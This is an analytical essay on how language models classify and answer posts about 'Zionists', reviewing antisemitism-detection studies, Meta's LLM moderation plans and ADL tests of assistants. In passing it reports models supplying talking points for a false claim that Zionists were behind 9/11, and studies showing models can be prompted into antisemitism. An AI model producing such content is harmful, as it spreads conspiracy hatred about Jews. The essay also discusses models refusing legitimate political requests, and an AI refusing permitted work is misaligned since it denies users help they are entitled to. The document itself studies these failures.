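With a policy prompt, the operator puts the rule in the model's instructions, adds a post and asks whether the post breaks the rule. The model's weights don't change. Meta dropped “I hate” from its list of banned expressions in January 2025, and a team using a policy prompt could have made the same change by deleting a line from the prompt.

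Suppose a prompt reads: “Remove insults aimed at Jews. Treat ‘Zionists’ as meaning Jews only if something else in the post shows it.” A model that follows this prompt will leave up “Zionists are fools”. If the operator shortens the second sentence to “Treat ‘Zionists’ as meaning Jews”, the same model should remove the post. A few words in the prompt can therefore change the outcome for thousands of posts, including kinds its writer never considered.

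A language model's verdict depends on its training as well as the prompt. The model has learned from a great deal of text, including arguments about antisemitism, and its developer has usually trained it to be careful with offensive material. If this training conflicts with the written rule, the model may follow its training instead.

### One sentence under three rules

“The Zionists bought this election” could refer to a pro-Israel lobby group's campaign spending, which anyone can check against public accounts. It could also repeat the old myth that Jews buy governments. The table shows what a model would have to decide if it were given only this sentence.

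| Rule | Question for the model | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's rule | Does buying an election count as an antisemitic stereotype about control? | Remove |
| IHRA definition | Does “Zionists” mean Jews? | Antisemitic |
| Jerusalem Declaration | Does anything besides hostility to Zionists point to Jews? | Not enough evidence |

Meta's July 2024 list doesn't include buying elections, but the list isn't complete, and the general standard bans the claim that Jews control political institutions. A model would probably treat the sentence as a version of that claim, even without separate evidence that the writer meant Jews.

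The IHRA definition's example about control over government refers only to Jews, so a model has to decide what “Zionists” means before applying it. I expect most models would label the sentence antisemitic, because the same accusation is so often made about Jews. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, whether a statement is coded antisemitism depends on its context, and this sentence is given without any.

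If the sentence appeared under a news report about the lobby group's spending, the political reading would be much more likely. That should change the verdict under the IHRA definition, but it might not change the verdict under Meta's rule, because the sentence still isn't “explicitly about the political movement”. If it appeared under a photograph of a synagogue, all three rules would lead to the same verdict.

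Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026) argue in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media following the October 7 Attacks* that the Jerusalem Declaration is difficult to apply by computer because many of its distinctions depend on context and intent that a post's text doesn't reveal. They based their own categories on the IHRA definition. That is a reasonable choice for a study of 125,718 posts, but a platform shouldn't choose a rule because it is easier to automate. The model lacks the same context whichever definition it uses, and a broader definition only makes it easier to reach a verdict without that context.

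### Eight models and 11,315 tweets

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight models on a larger version of the Indiana dataset. It contains 11,315 tweets from January 2019 to April 2023, and annotators using the IHRA definition labelled 1,953 of them (17%) as antisemitic. The models, which anyone can download, came from Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. They were released between July 2024 and March 2025, so they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

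The simplest prompt asked whether a tweet was antisemitic without defining the word. A second added the two-sentence core of the IHRA definition, and a third added its examples and explanatory text. A fourth also told the model to think step by step. The fifth, which Patel and colleagues call Guided-CoT, gave the full definition and five steps:

1. Break the post into parts and explain what each conveys.
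2. Check for sarcasm, criticism, quotation, news reporting, coded language and ambiguity.
3. Decide whether the writer is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and its examples.
5. Decide whether the writer's stance is favourable to the Jewish community.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 got the best result on the whole dataset, an F1 score of 0.66, with the guided prompt. Patel and colleagues ran the model 30 times on each tweet and took the majority verdict. It scored 0.09 lower when the prompt had the same definition but not the five steps.

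They also tested this model on the dataset's first version, to compare it with a GPT-3.5 model that the Decoding Antisemitism project had trained on its own labelled comments. The last two columns below are calculated from the precision and recall for that version's 1,250 antisemitic tweets.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 with guided prompt | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | about 460 | about 275 |
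| GPT-3.5 trained on labelled comments | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 | about 610 | about 250 |

The prompted model would have wrongly removed about 150 fewer tweets than the GPT-3.5 model and missed about 25 more. This is a good result for a model that nobody had trained for the task. But Patel and colleagues designed their prompt using the Indiana tweets, whereas the GPT-3.5 model was trained on other material, so the comparison somewhat favours the prompt.

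Taking a majority vote across 30 runs added little, since a single run of the same model scored 0.72. With the guided prompt, the model wrote an average of 372 tokens (words or pieces of words) per tweet, almost three times as many as with the definition and examples alone. A platform with billions of posts would therefore have good reason to run the model only once per post.

### Why adding the definition didn't always help

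When Patel and colleagues added the core definition to the simplest prompt, most models' scores stayed the same or fell slightly. Adding the examples raised most models' scores but lowered those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral.

Patel and colleagues suggest that the IHRA definition may have appeared less often in these two models' training data, since neither mentioned it when asked to define antisemitism. But the DeepSeek model didn't mention it either, and its score didn't fall.

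Part of the problem may be that the IHRA definition gives poor instructions for labelling tweets. The models didn't receive the longer guideline that the Indiana annotators used, so the test scored them against a more detailed rule than the one in their prompt.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results from adding definitions. The models classified reports of incidents instead of posts. Definitions of each type of incident raised GPT-4o's average F1 score for rhetoric from 56% to 67%, and its score for tropes from historical antisemitism, the type closest to coded use, from 62% to 75%. But definitions also made a small Llama model flag 13% of reports about harmless Jewish events as antisemitic, up from 2%.

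Patel and colleagues removed the five steps one at a time to find out which mattered. The checks for sarcasm and quotation, for promotion or awareness, and for the writer's stance were the most useful. Removing the fourth step, the comparison with the IHRA definition, may have improved most models' scores. The instructions still included the definition, but the guided prompt seems to have helped mainly by having the models consider who was speaking and with what attitude.

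The fifth step would work poorly on posts about “Zionists”. Someone who writes “The Zionists in the Senate voted for the arms package” expresses no stance towards the Jewish community. A model that treats the lack of a favourable stance as hostility will flag too many posts. The step also assumes that the post is about Jews, which is what the moderator needs to find out.

A high score in these tests therefore doesn't prove that a model is following the written rule. It may be applying a notion of antisemitism learned in training that happens to match the annotators'. To check, a tester could give the model the same posts under two conflicting rules, such as Meta's rule and the Jerusalem Declaration, and see whether its verdicts change on the posts that the rules classify differently. Patel and colleagues used only one policy, the IHRA definition.

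### Posts that every model got wrong

Patel and colleagues then reviewed 260 tweets for which all eight models, using the guided prompt, gave the same wrong answer. They sorted the tweets by the apparent cause of the mistake.

| Feature of the tweet | Share |
|---|---|
| Tone, offensive language or stereotypes | 28% |
| Quotation or news reporting | 25% |
| Opinion | 21% |
| Typing errors or unrelated subjects | 8% |
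| Sarcasm | 6% |
| Religious belief | 6% |

Most of the wrongful flags were in the first group. One tweet read, “Weapons made in Israel are used for genocide, for ethnic cleansing,” followed by two links. The annotators had labelled it not antisemitic, and Patel and colleagues agreed that it contained no antisemitic trope under the IHRA definition. The tweet doesn't mention Jews, a conspiracy, or who used the weapons. Palestinian rights groups predicted that Meta would wrongly remove this kind of political speech, although the test used research prompts, not Meta's own system.

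Most of the missed violations were in the second group. One tweet reported that France 24 had fired a Palestinian journalist for supporting her people and exposing “Israel's crimes”. The annotators labelled it antisemitic, but none of the models did. The models' answer seems reasonable from the text alone, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some labels depended on context the models didn't have.

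In other cases the models had all the information they needed. The large Llama model correctly labelled a joke about George Soros controlling all Jews as sarcasm but flagged it anyway. In another tweet, the writer had apparently typed “kikes” when she meant “likes”. The model's explanation said that the tweet didn't target Jews, but the model still flagged it. Its stated reason was that the IHRA definition lists the slur as an example of antisemitism, but the definition doesn't list any slurs. If a platform gave users explanations like this one, users who appealed would be contesting a rule that doesn't exist.

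The test also required a yes or a no for every prompt, and Patel and colleagues treated replies such as "Cannot be determined without context" as invalid. Google's Gemma 3 12B gave an invalid reply about 15% of the time, usually because it didn't choose between yes and no. Such replies make a model harder to score, but one may be the best answer for "The Zionists bought this election". A platform could allow "unclear" as an answer and send those posts to a person.

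### Israel in 26 categories

Wiedemann and Wehrend gave their models a much more detailed rule, in a prompt that described 26 categories of antisemitism with a definition, distinguishing features and examples for each. They collected German-language Facebook and Telegram posts from the three months on either side of 7 October 2023, using search words that included the German adjective for “Zionist”. They tested the prompt on 803 posts labelled by a student finishing a master's degree in antisemitism research. A second person labelled about half of these posts and agreed with the student 86% of the time on whether a post was antisemitic.

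OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b got an F1 score of 0.79 when deciding whether a post was antisemitic at all. Google's newer Gemma 4 31B did best, with 0.83, but Wiedemann and Wehrend used gpt-oss for the full dataset because it was about five times faster.

These scores are much higher than the 0.66 on the Indiana tweets, but the test sets contain different shares of antisemitic posts. Judging by the published scores, a little over a third of the German test posts were antisemitic, compared with 17% of the Indiana tweets. Suppose a model catches 80% of antisemitic posts and wrongly flags 8% of the others. Its F1 score would be 0.82 on a set like the German one and 0.73 on a set like the Indiana one, where a larger share of its flags would be wrong. If only 2% of posts were antisemitic, more than four-fifths of its flags would be wrong.

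The table shows how well gpt-oss identified some of the Israel-related categories, and how well the two people agreed on them.

| Category | Posts in test set | Human agreement (kappa) | gpt-oss F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott calls | 17 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Comparison with colonialism | 14 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Comparison with apartheid | 23 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accusation of genocide | 61 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
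| Comparison with Nazis | 21 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Israel as a racist state | 17 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Denial of Israel's right to exist | 15 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Israel solely to blame for the conflict | 17 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Most categories contain so few posts that a handful of different answers could change a score considerably. Still, the model did best where a post is likely to contain a telltale word, such as “boycott” or “apartheid”, and badly where it had to work out what the writer was claiming. In the last category the two people hardly agreed either, so the rule itself may be too vague. The model also had an F1 score of only 0.27 for insults aimed at Jews or Israelis because of their identity. Meta's rule requires a moderator to make a similar judgement about “Zionists are fools”.

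The model did better on the category closest to coded use, which covers stories of secret power. Its definition explicitly includes supposed “Zionist” power as well as Jewish and Israeli power. The model found 72% of these posts, and 77% of the posts it put in the category belonged there. Wiedemann and Wehrend don't give separate results for posts that used the word “Zionist”.

A high score for a category doesn't settle whether that category should count as antisemitism. Wiedemann and Wehrend note that more and more observers think Israel's conduct in Gaza meets the characteristics of genocide, but argue that it probably didn't yet during the period they studied. Whether an accusation of genocide belongs in their codebook depends on a disputed question of fact and on the date of the post. If the tweet about Israeli weapons had accused Israel of genocide against Palestinians, it would probably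 have counted as antisemitic under their codebook. The Indiana annotators might not have labeled it that way, even though both groups started from the IHRA definition.

Wiedemann and Wehrend also tested whether models did better when shown the account's name. A newspaper such as *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a German Jewish weekly, often reports on antisemitism but is unlikely to express it. Seeing the name raised no model's precision by more than about 0.04, and the newest models gained almost nothing, though Wiedemann and Wehrend describe the fall in wrongful flags as drastic. Platforms should be wary of including names in any case, because a model might judge “Zionists are criminals” differently depending on whether the writer's name sounded Jewish or Arab.

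The newer models weren't consistently better. Gemma 3 27B, from 2025, found 94% of the antisemitic posts, but 38% of its flags were wrong. Gemma 4 31B found 80%, and 14% of its flags were wrong, which is a much better balance for a platform worried about wrongful removals. But Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model from the same generation, missed more than half of the antisemitic posts.

### Leaving out the disputed cases

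Halevy and colleagues avoided much of the argument about Israel by choosing incidents that they thought both the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration would treat as antisemitic. They used 4,410 incident reports from the AMCHA Initiative, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism at universities, and 4,522 incidents recorded by the ADL. They left out incidents that AMCHA had labelled only as anti-Israel, a category it divides into denying Jews self-determination, demonising Israel and boycott activity.

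For comparison, GPT-4o wrote reports of harmless events, such as a Passover seder and a Jewish folk dance class. Without definitions in its prompt, it recognised 94% of the campus incidents as antisemitic and flagged none of the harmless events. But none of the harmless events was an angry protest against Israel. A model that flagged every hostile mention of Jews or Israel could have done just as well, so these results are weak evidence of how GPT-4o would handle “Zionist”.

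Halevy and colleagues used a prompt that defined discrimination to include excluding Jewish students or staff because of their “perceived association with Israel”. If the organisers of a student meeting put up a “No Zionists allowed” sign and turned away a Jewish student, a model following this prompt would probably call the incident antisemitic. Meta's rule allows a post announcing the same ban, unless the context indicates that “Zionists” refers to Jews or Israelis. A platform that used the researchers' prompt would therefore be applying a different rule from Meta's.

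### Language models at Meta

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years, and emphasised severe violations such as scams and illegal content. Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) that Meta had started testing tools built on large language models and planned to rely less on outside companies that supply human moderators. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to deploy the new systems.

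Benjamin Good, Meta's director of content policy, said at a conference in April that language models are “really good at understanding coded language and context” (Jewish Insider, *Meta defends content moderation policies, touts usage of AI*, 2026). He added that Meta had to be “extremely positive” that a model understood its written policies before relying on it.

Good was talking about Holocaust denial, which is an easier case. Meta bans it, so a model that detects denial hidden in a post has found a violation. A model that too readily treats “Zionist” as code for “Jew” will remove political speech. Good gave no accuracy figures for either subject.

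The Oversight Board is more cautious. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, a response to the March announcement, its co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users. On 1 October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asked for public comments on how companies should use language models, and warned that such models can be biased, make things up, and “struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language”.

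This is nearly the opposite of what Good said about coded language. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, but the call for comments includes no results from it. The Board's questions included how companies should test and audit these systems, and when a post should go to a human reviewer. A useful audit for “Zionist” would have to include plenty of permitted political posts.

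In its reply to the Board that month, CyberWell (2026) said language models could help platforms review more posts and explain their decisions better, but warned that coded language, jokes and disclaimers can make hateful posts look harmless. One of its examples is the juice box emoji, which some users substitute for “Jews” because “juice” sounds similar. CyberWell's chief executive, Tal-Or Cohen Montemayor, said in The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* that AI could take platforms “beyond slur lists toward context-based decisions”, provided experts advised them.

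The choice of experts would affect the rule. CyberWell relies on the IHRA definition, while 7amleh objects to that definition's influence on Meta. If Meta asked each group for examples to put in a policy prompt, it could get two quite different versions of the same rule.

CyberWell also pointed out that automated filters often classify a comment without processing the post above it, The Jerusalem Post reported. Under a news story about the murder of Israeli embassy workers in Washington, some commenters praised Hitler as “the half moustache guy”. The meaning of comments about “Zionists” often depends on the original post in the same way. A language model can use both texts, but only if the platform includes them in the prompt.

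## How do AI assistants answer when users write about “Zionists”?

A language model that moderates posts has to decide whether each one stays up. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has more options, because in one reply it can ask the user who they mean by “Zionists”, answer the political part of their question and reject a conspiracy theory.

Suppose a user asks, "Why do the Zionists decide what the news says about Gaza?" A Meta moderator might well remove this as a claim that Zionists control the media. An assistant can reply that no single group decides what the news says, describe how Israel's government and pro-Israel organisations try to influence coverage, and mention that the claim repeats an old one about Jews. This reply would suit both a reader annoyed by his newspaper and a believer in a Jewish plot, so the assistant doesn't need to find out which one is asking.

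A clarifying question is worth asking only when the answer would change the reply. If someone wants help with a speech about what “the Zionists” did to his town, the assistant needs to know whether he means a militia in 1948, settlers or the present army. A user who means Jews can lie and say he means politicians, but the assistant will then write about politicians, and the result will be less useful to him.

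Because an assistant writes text itself rather than judging someone else's, as a moderator does, its developer can reasonably decline to have it write insults that Meta would let users post. A refusal restricts users less than a deletion would, because they can still write the insult themselves.

### Four requests

**Explaining Zionism** requires a definition, and the definition is disputed. In the Jewish Federations' survey, Zionist and anti-Zionist Jews tended to mean different things by the word, so an assistant that adopts one group's definition without comment has taken a side. A good answer would start with undisputed history and then say who holds which view. Many Zionists describe the movement as self-determination for a persecuted people. According to Rutgers CSRR (2025), a research centre at Rutgers Law School, scholars in settler colonial studies depict Israel as a settler colony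 and a structurally violent state from its inception. A long answer should include both descriptions, but a two-sentence answer will probably leave one side feeling left out.

A student preparing for a debate might ask an assistant to argue against Zionism, which is a normal request. A good answer would make the real case, including the displacement of Palestinians, the demand for equal citizenship and the religious objections of some Jews, without bringing in claims about Jewish money or divided loyalties. The assistant should put as much effort into the case for Zionism if the student's opponent asks for it.

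A developer that followed the IHRA definition might have the assistant refuse to argue that Israel's existence is a racist endeavour, or have it make the argument with a warning attached. A developer that followed the Jerusalem Declaration would have no reason to do either unless something else suggested that the target was Jews. The warning would irritate a student who knows that the assistant wouldn't attach one to a speech against Scottish nationalism. Defenders of the warning could answer that people seldom attack Scottish nationalism to disguise hatred of Scots.

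**Endorsing the claim that “Zionists” control the media** is different, because the claim is false whether the user means Jews or supporters of Israel. If the user asks for talking points in its favour, a good answer would refuse to present it as true. Since a refusal alone wouldn't correct the user, it would also explain why the claim is wrong and offer something the user can check, such as who owns a particular newspaper.

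People can reasonably disagree about whether the assistant should mention antisemitism to a user who hasn't mentioned Jews. He may feel accused of something he never thought. But if he picked up the phrase innocently, he would probably want to know why others will object to it. The assistant can explain the history of the claim without guessing at his motives.

An assistant that searches the web also has to be careful about its sources, because a search for “Zionists control the media” is likely to find pages by people who believe it. In *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism*, Morgan Clark, a researcher at the ADL, told the journalist Adler that one model answered a prompt about the Holocaust by citing an article in The Unz Review that referred to “Jewish financiers”.

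Requests for abuse of “Zionists” can range from satirical verse about a cabinet minister to comparisons with vermin. A developer could avoid much of the difficulty by having its assistant write satire about any political movement but refuse to dehumanise its members. The assistant would then refuse to write “Zionists are vermin” for the same reason it would refuse “socialists are vermin”, without having to decide whether the user meant Jews. It would still need to detect when satire about “Zionists” turned into mockery of Jews, such as jokes about noses or synagogues.

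Some people would object that this ignores the history of “Zionist” as a code word for “Jew”. Others would object if the assistant wrote crude jokes about socialists but refused to write them about Zionists.

Users also ask assistants to summarise or translate other people's writing. A translator should normally keep "Zionists" as "Zionists", even when the writer plainly means Jews, and can add a note about the coded use. Replacing the word with "Jews" would attribute to the writer an open attack that they had avoided making.

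### Developers' general rules

Developers publish general instructions for how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to treat contested political questions objectively and prohibits hateful content aimed at protected groups. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions and discourages it from volunteering opinions on the most divisive ones.

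A request about “Zionists” can fall under either kind of rule, depending on whom the user means. General principles don't settle which rule applies, so the developer still has to train the model to tell the uses apart or give it more detailed guidance.

### The ADL's multiple-choice test

The ADL published tests of AI models in March 2025 and January 2026. Only the later tests have a category for prompts about Zionists, but the earlier ones show how much a test's format can affect the result.

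The ADL's *Generating Hate* tested how far GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama agreed with 86 statements. The models had to choose one of four lettered options, from “strongly agree” to “strongly disagree”. Scores ran from 1 for the most biased answer to 4 for the least biased, so strong agreement scored 1 on a biased statement and 4 where agreement was the unbiased answer. Each model responded to every statement 100 times, for a total of 8,600 answers per model.

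The statements fell into six categories, including the war in Gaza, bias against Jews and bias against Israel. Every model scored worse on bias against Israel than on bias against Jews, and the gap was especially large for GPT and Claude. Llama had the worst overall average.

In a comparison close to a substitution test, the researchers asked the models whether the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and separately whether “the Jews” were. The models showed no bias on the question about the government, but all except GPT showed what the ADL called significant bias on the question about Jews. A third question about “the Zionists” would have helped show whether the models treat the two terms alike.

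The scale works well for that claim, which an informed person should strongly disagree with, but less well for political statements. Someone who only "somewhat" disagrees with a harsh judgement of Israel's conduct may think the matter is complicated, but still loses a point. The ADL acknowledges that its scale may conflate factual errors with prejudice.

Another problem is that the question asked for “the most likely answer”, which a model could take as an instruction to predict what most people would say. Meta also objected that people don't normally ask assistants to choose from a list of prepared answers, according to Jewish News' *Leading AI tools show antisemitic and anti-Israel bias, ADL finds*.

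Refusals also make the averages harder to interpret, because the researchers left them out. A model that refused a statement 90 times and strongly disagreed with it 10 times would get a perfect score of 4. Llama gave no usable answer 26% of the time, compared with 1% for Gemini. Claude refused several statements every time, all about Israel or the war.

The ADL was unsure how to interpret these refusals. *Generating Hate* says that a refusal may show that a model has recognised a prejudiced question, but suggests that it could also be another form of bias. The ADL's press release, *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025), was more critical and called the higher rate of refusals on Israel a “troubling inconsistency”. But if a model may answer “Zionism is racism” only with a letter from A to D, declining to choose is a reasonable way to stay neutral. If it could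 write a paragraph, it could explain the dispute.

The researchers also introduced the user by name, using two Jewish, two Arab and two Anglo-American names. Average scores fell slightly, from 3.57 without a name to 3.4 with one. Most of the drop came from the men's names in all three groups, so it doesn't suggest that the models were simply matching their answers to the assumed views of Jewish and Arab users. The ADL doesn't explain the difference between men's and women's names.

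### The ADL's index

The second test allowed longer replies. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (ADL, 2026) describes an index based on more than 25,000 chats that ADL researchers held with six models between August and October 2025. The index covers “anti-Jewish” content, “anti-Zionist” content and extremism. For each subject, the researchers used survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, requests to summarise documents, and images. They meant the prompts to resemble those of ordinary users, not people trying to defeat the models' safeguards. People and AI models both assessed the replies.

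In JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, Daniel Kelley of the ADL explained that a model scored higher if it refused an antisemitic request and explained why, and lower if it did as the user asked. The first test would have left such a refusal out of the average.

The table combines the scores JNS reported with the versions named in Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford*.

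| Model | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49 |
| Llama 4 | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

These models are all at least a year old, and the ADL warned when it published the scores that newer versions might do better or worse. The table is better evidence of how much assistants differed in 2025 than a guide to which one to use now. The ranking also differs from the first test's, in which Claude was among the models the ADL criticised most for bias against Israel. Claude may have improved, but the ADL had also changed the test.

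Grok's results support Meta's complaint about multiple-choice questions, because a model can apparently choose the right answer and still write something bad when asked for a paragraph. According to Gizmodo, Grok had a near-perfect score on the survey questions about anti-Zionist bias and did even better on those about Jews. Yet it scored zero on 5 of the 15 combinations of subject and format. If the ADL weighted all 15 equally, those two survey results would account for more than half of Grok's overall score.

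Most of the models were better at rebutting classic claims about Jews, such as that they control the media, than at rebutting the anti-Zionist content. The ADL did not give a figure for the gap in its announcement. It reported that the models did worst on extremist material and that summaries were the weakest format. Some summaries supplied arguments that Jews control the financial system, without any counterargument or indication that the theory was harmful.

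Kelley told JNS that in one image test, researchers showed the models a magazine cover claiming that Zionists were behind the 11 September attacks and asked for talking points to support the claim. The models supplied them “in many cases”. This was a failure under any reading of “Zionists”, because the claim is false about Jews, Israelis and supporters of Israel.

### Prejudice or politics?

Other items in the anti-Zionist category are harder to score. Clark told Adler that its subcategories include calls to ban Zionists, but a call to ban them from a country is very different from a call to ban them from a student society. If an ADL assessor marks down an assistant for helping a student society announce such a ban, the index is applying a stricter standard than Meta's rule, which would normally allow the post.

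Many critics would object to the category itself, because it groups opposition to a political movement with prejudice against a people. Gizmodo noted in passing that antisemitism and anti-Zionism “are two different things”. Evolve's *Weaponizing Definitions*, a criticism of the IHRA definition published by the Jewish organisation Reconstructing Judaism, argues that treating all anti-Zionism as antisemitism labels many committed Jews as antisemites and lets others dismiss them. The piece doesn't discuss AI, but an assistant that learned to avoid everything in such a category might refuse to explain what those Jews believe.

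The ADL's own definitions partly answer the objection. In its announcement, the ADL says the category covers “antisemitism that targets Zionists or Zionism”, which sounds narrower than all opposition to Zionism. Under that description, an argument for a single state with equal rights need not count as harmful. But Clark described the ADL's position more broadly, as defining antisemitism “as encompassing both anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist aspects”. The objection still stands because this description doesn't distinguish ordinary opposition to Zionism from the antisemitic kind.

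The magazine cover is the ADL's best reply to the objection, because helping to spread that claim is not a defense of anyone's politics. The objection is stronger for items about Zionism as an idea. If a user asks for a summary of an essay that calls Zionism a colonial movement, a fair summary would give the essay's argument and attribute it to the writer. An assessor who expected counterarguments, as the ADL did for theories about Jews and finance, would give that accurate summary a low score.

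The models did worse on anti-Zionist content, possibly because they missed familiar stories about Jews when the text said “Zionists”, which would be a serious fault. Or they may have treated some of the ADL's items as political opinions and helped the user express them, which in some cases would be correct. Separate scores for conspiracy theories, calls for exclusion and arguments about Zionism would help show how much each explanation contributes.

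### Testing the word itself

The ADL has some of the material for a direct comparison. Clark told Adler that researchers sometimes replaced “Jews” with “Zionists” in the statements they tested, including the one about 11 September. But the overall difference between the anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist categories doesn't measure the effect of that change, because the categories also cover different subjects, such as Holocaust denial in the first and calls to ban people in the second.

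Academic tests have mostly been about Jews. Halevy and colleagues describe WinoSemitism, which Felkner and colleagues published in 2024, as a set of stereotypical statements taken directly from a survey of the Jewish community. Asking Jews which stereotypes they encounter is a good way to choose test material, and it relies less on one organisation's definition of antisemitism. But the benchmark was built to measure bias against Jews, and a model that rejects a stereotype about Jews may still accept it about “Zionists”, or may reject every criticism of Zionists as a stereotype.

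Halevy and colleagues also cite Dutta and colleagues (2024) and Gutman and Gilead (2025) as evidence that people can prompt commercial models to produce both open and covert antisemitism. This shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often an ordinary question about “Zionists” gets a bad answer.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the word “Zionist” on assistants' replies. A study could adapt the substitution test by making the same request about “Jews”, “Zionists” and the supporters of some other political movement. As with classifiers, the test would have to include legitimate political material. For example, an assistant should refuse to write talking points for “Zionists planned 11 September”, but should help with “Give me the best arguments against Zionism.”

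The researchers would then have to count endorsements of false claims separately from refusals of legitimate requests. A combined score could hide the difference between a model that writes propaganda and one that won't discuss Zionism. They could also record whether the assistant accused the user of antisemitism without evidence, since a reply can be accurate about Zionism and still be unfair to the person who asked.
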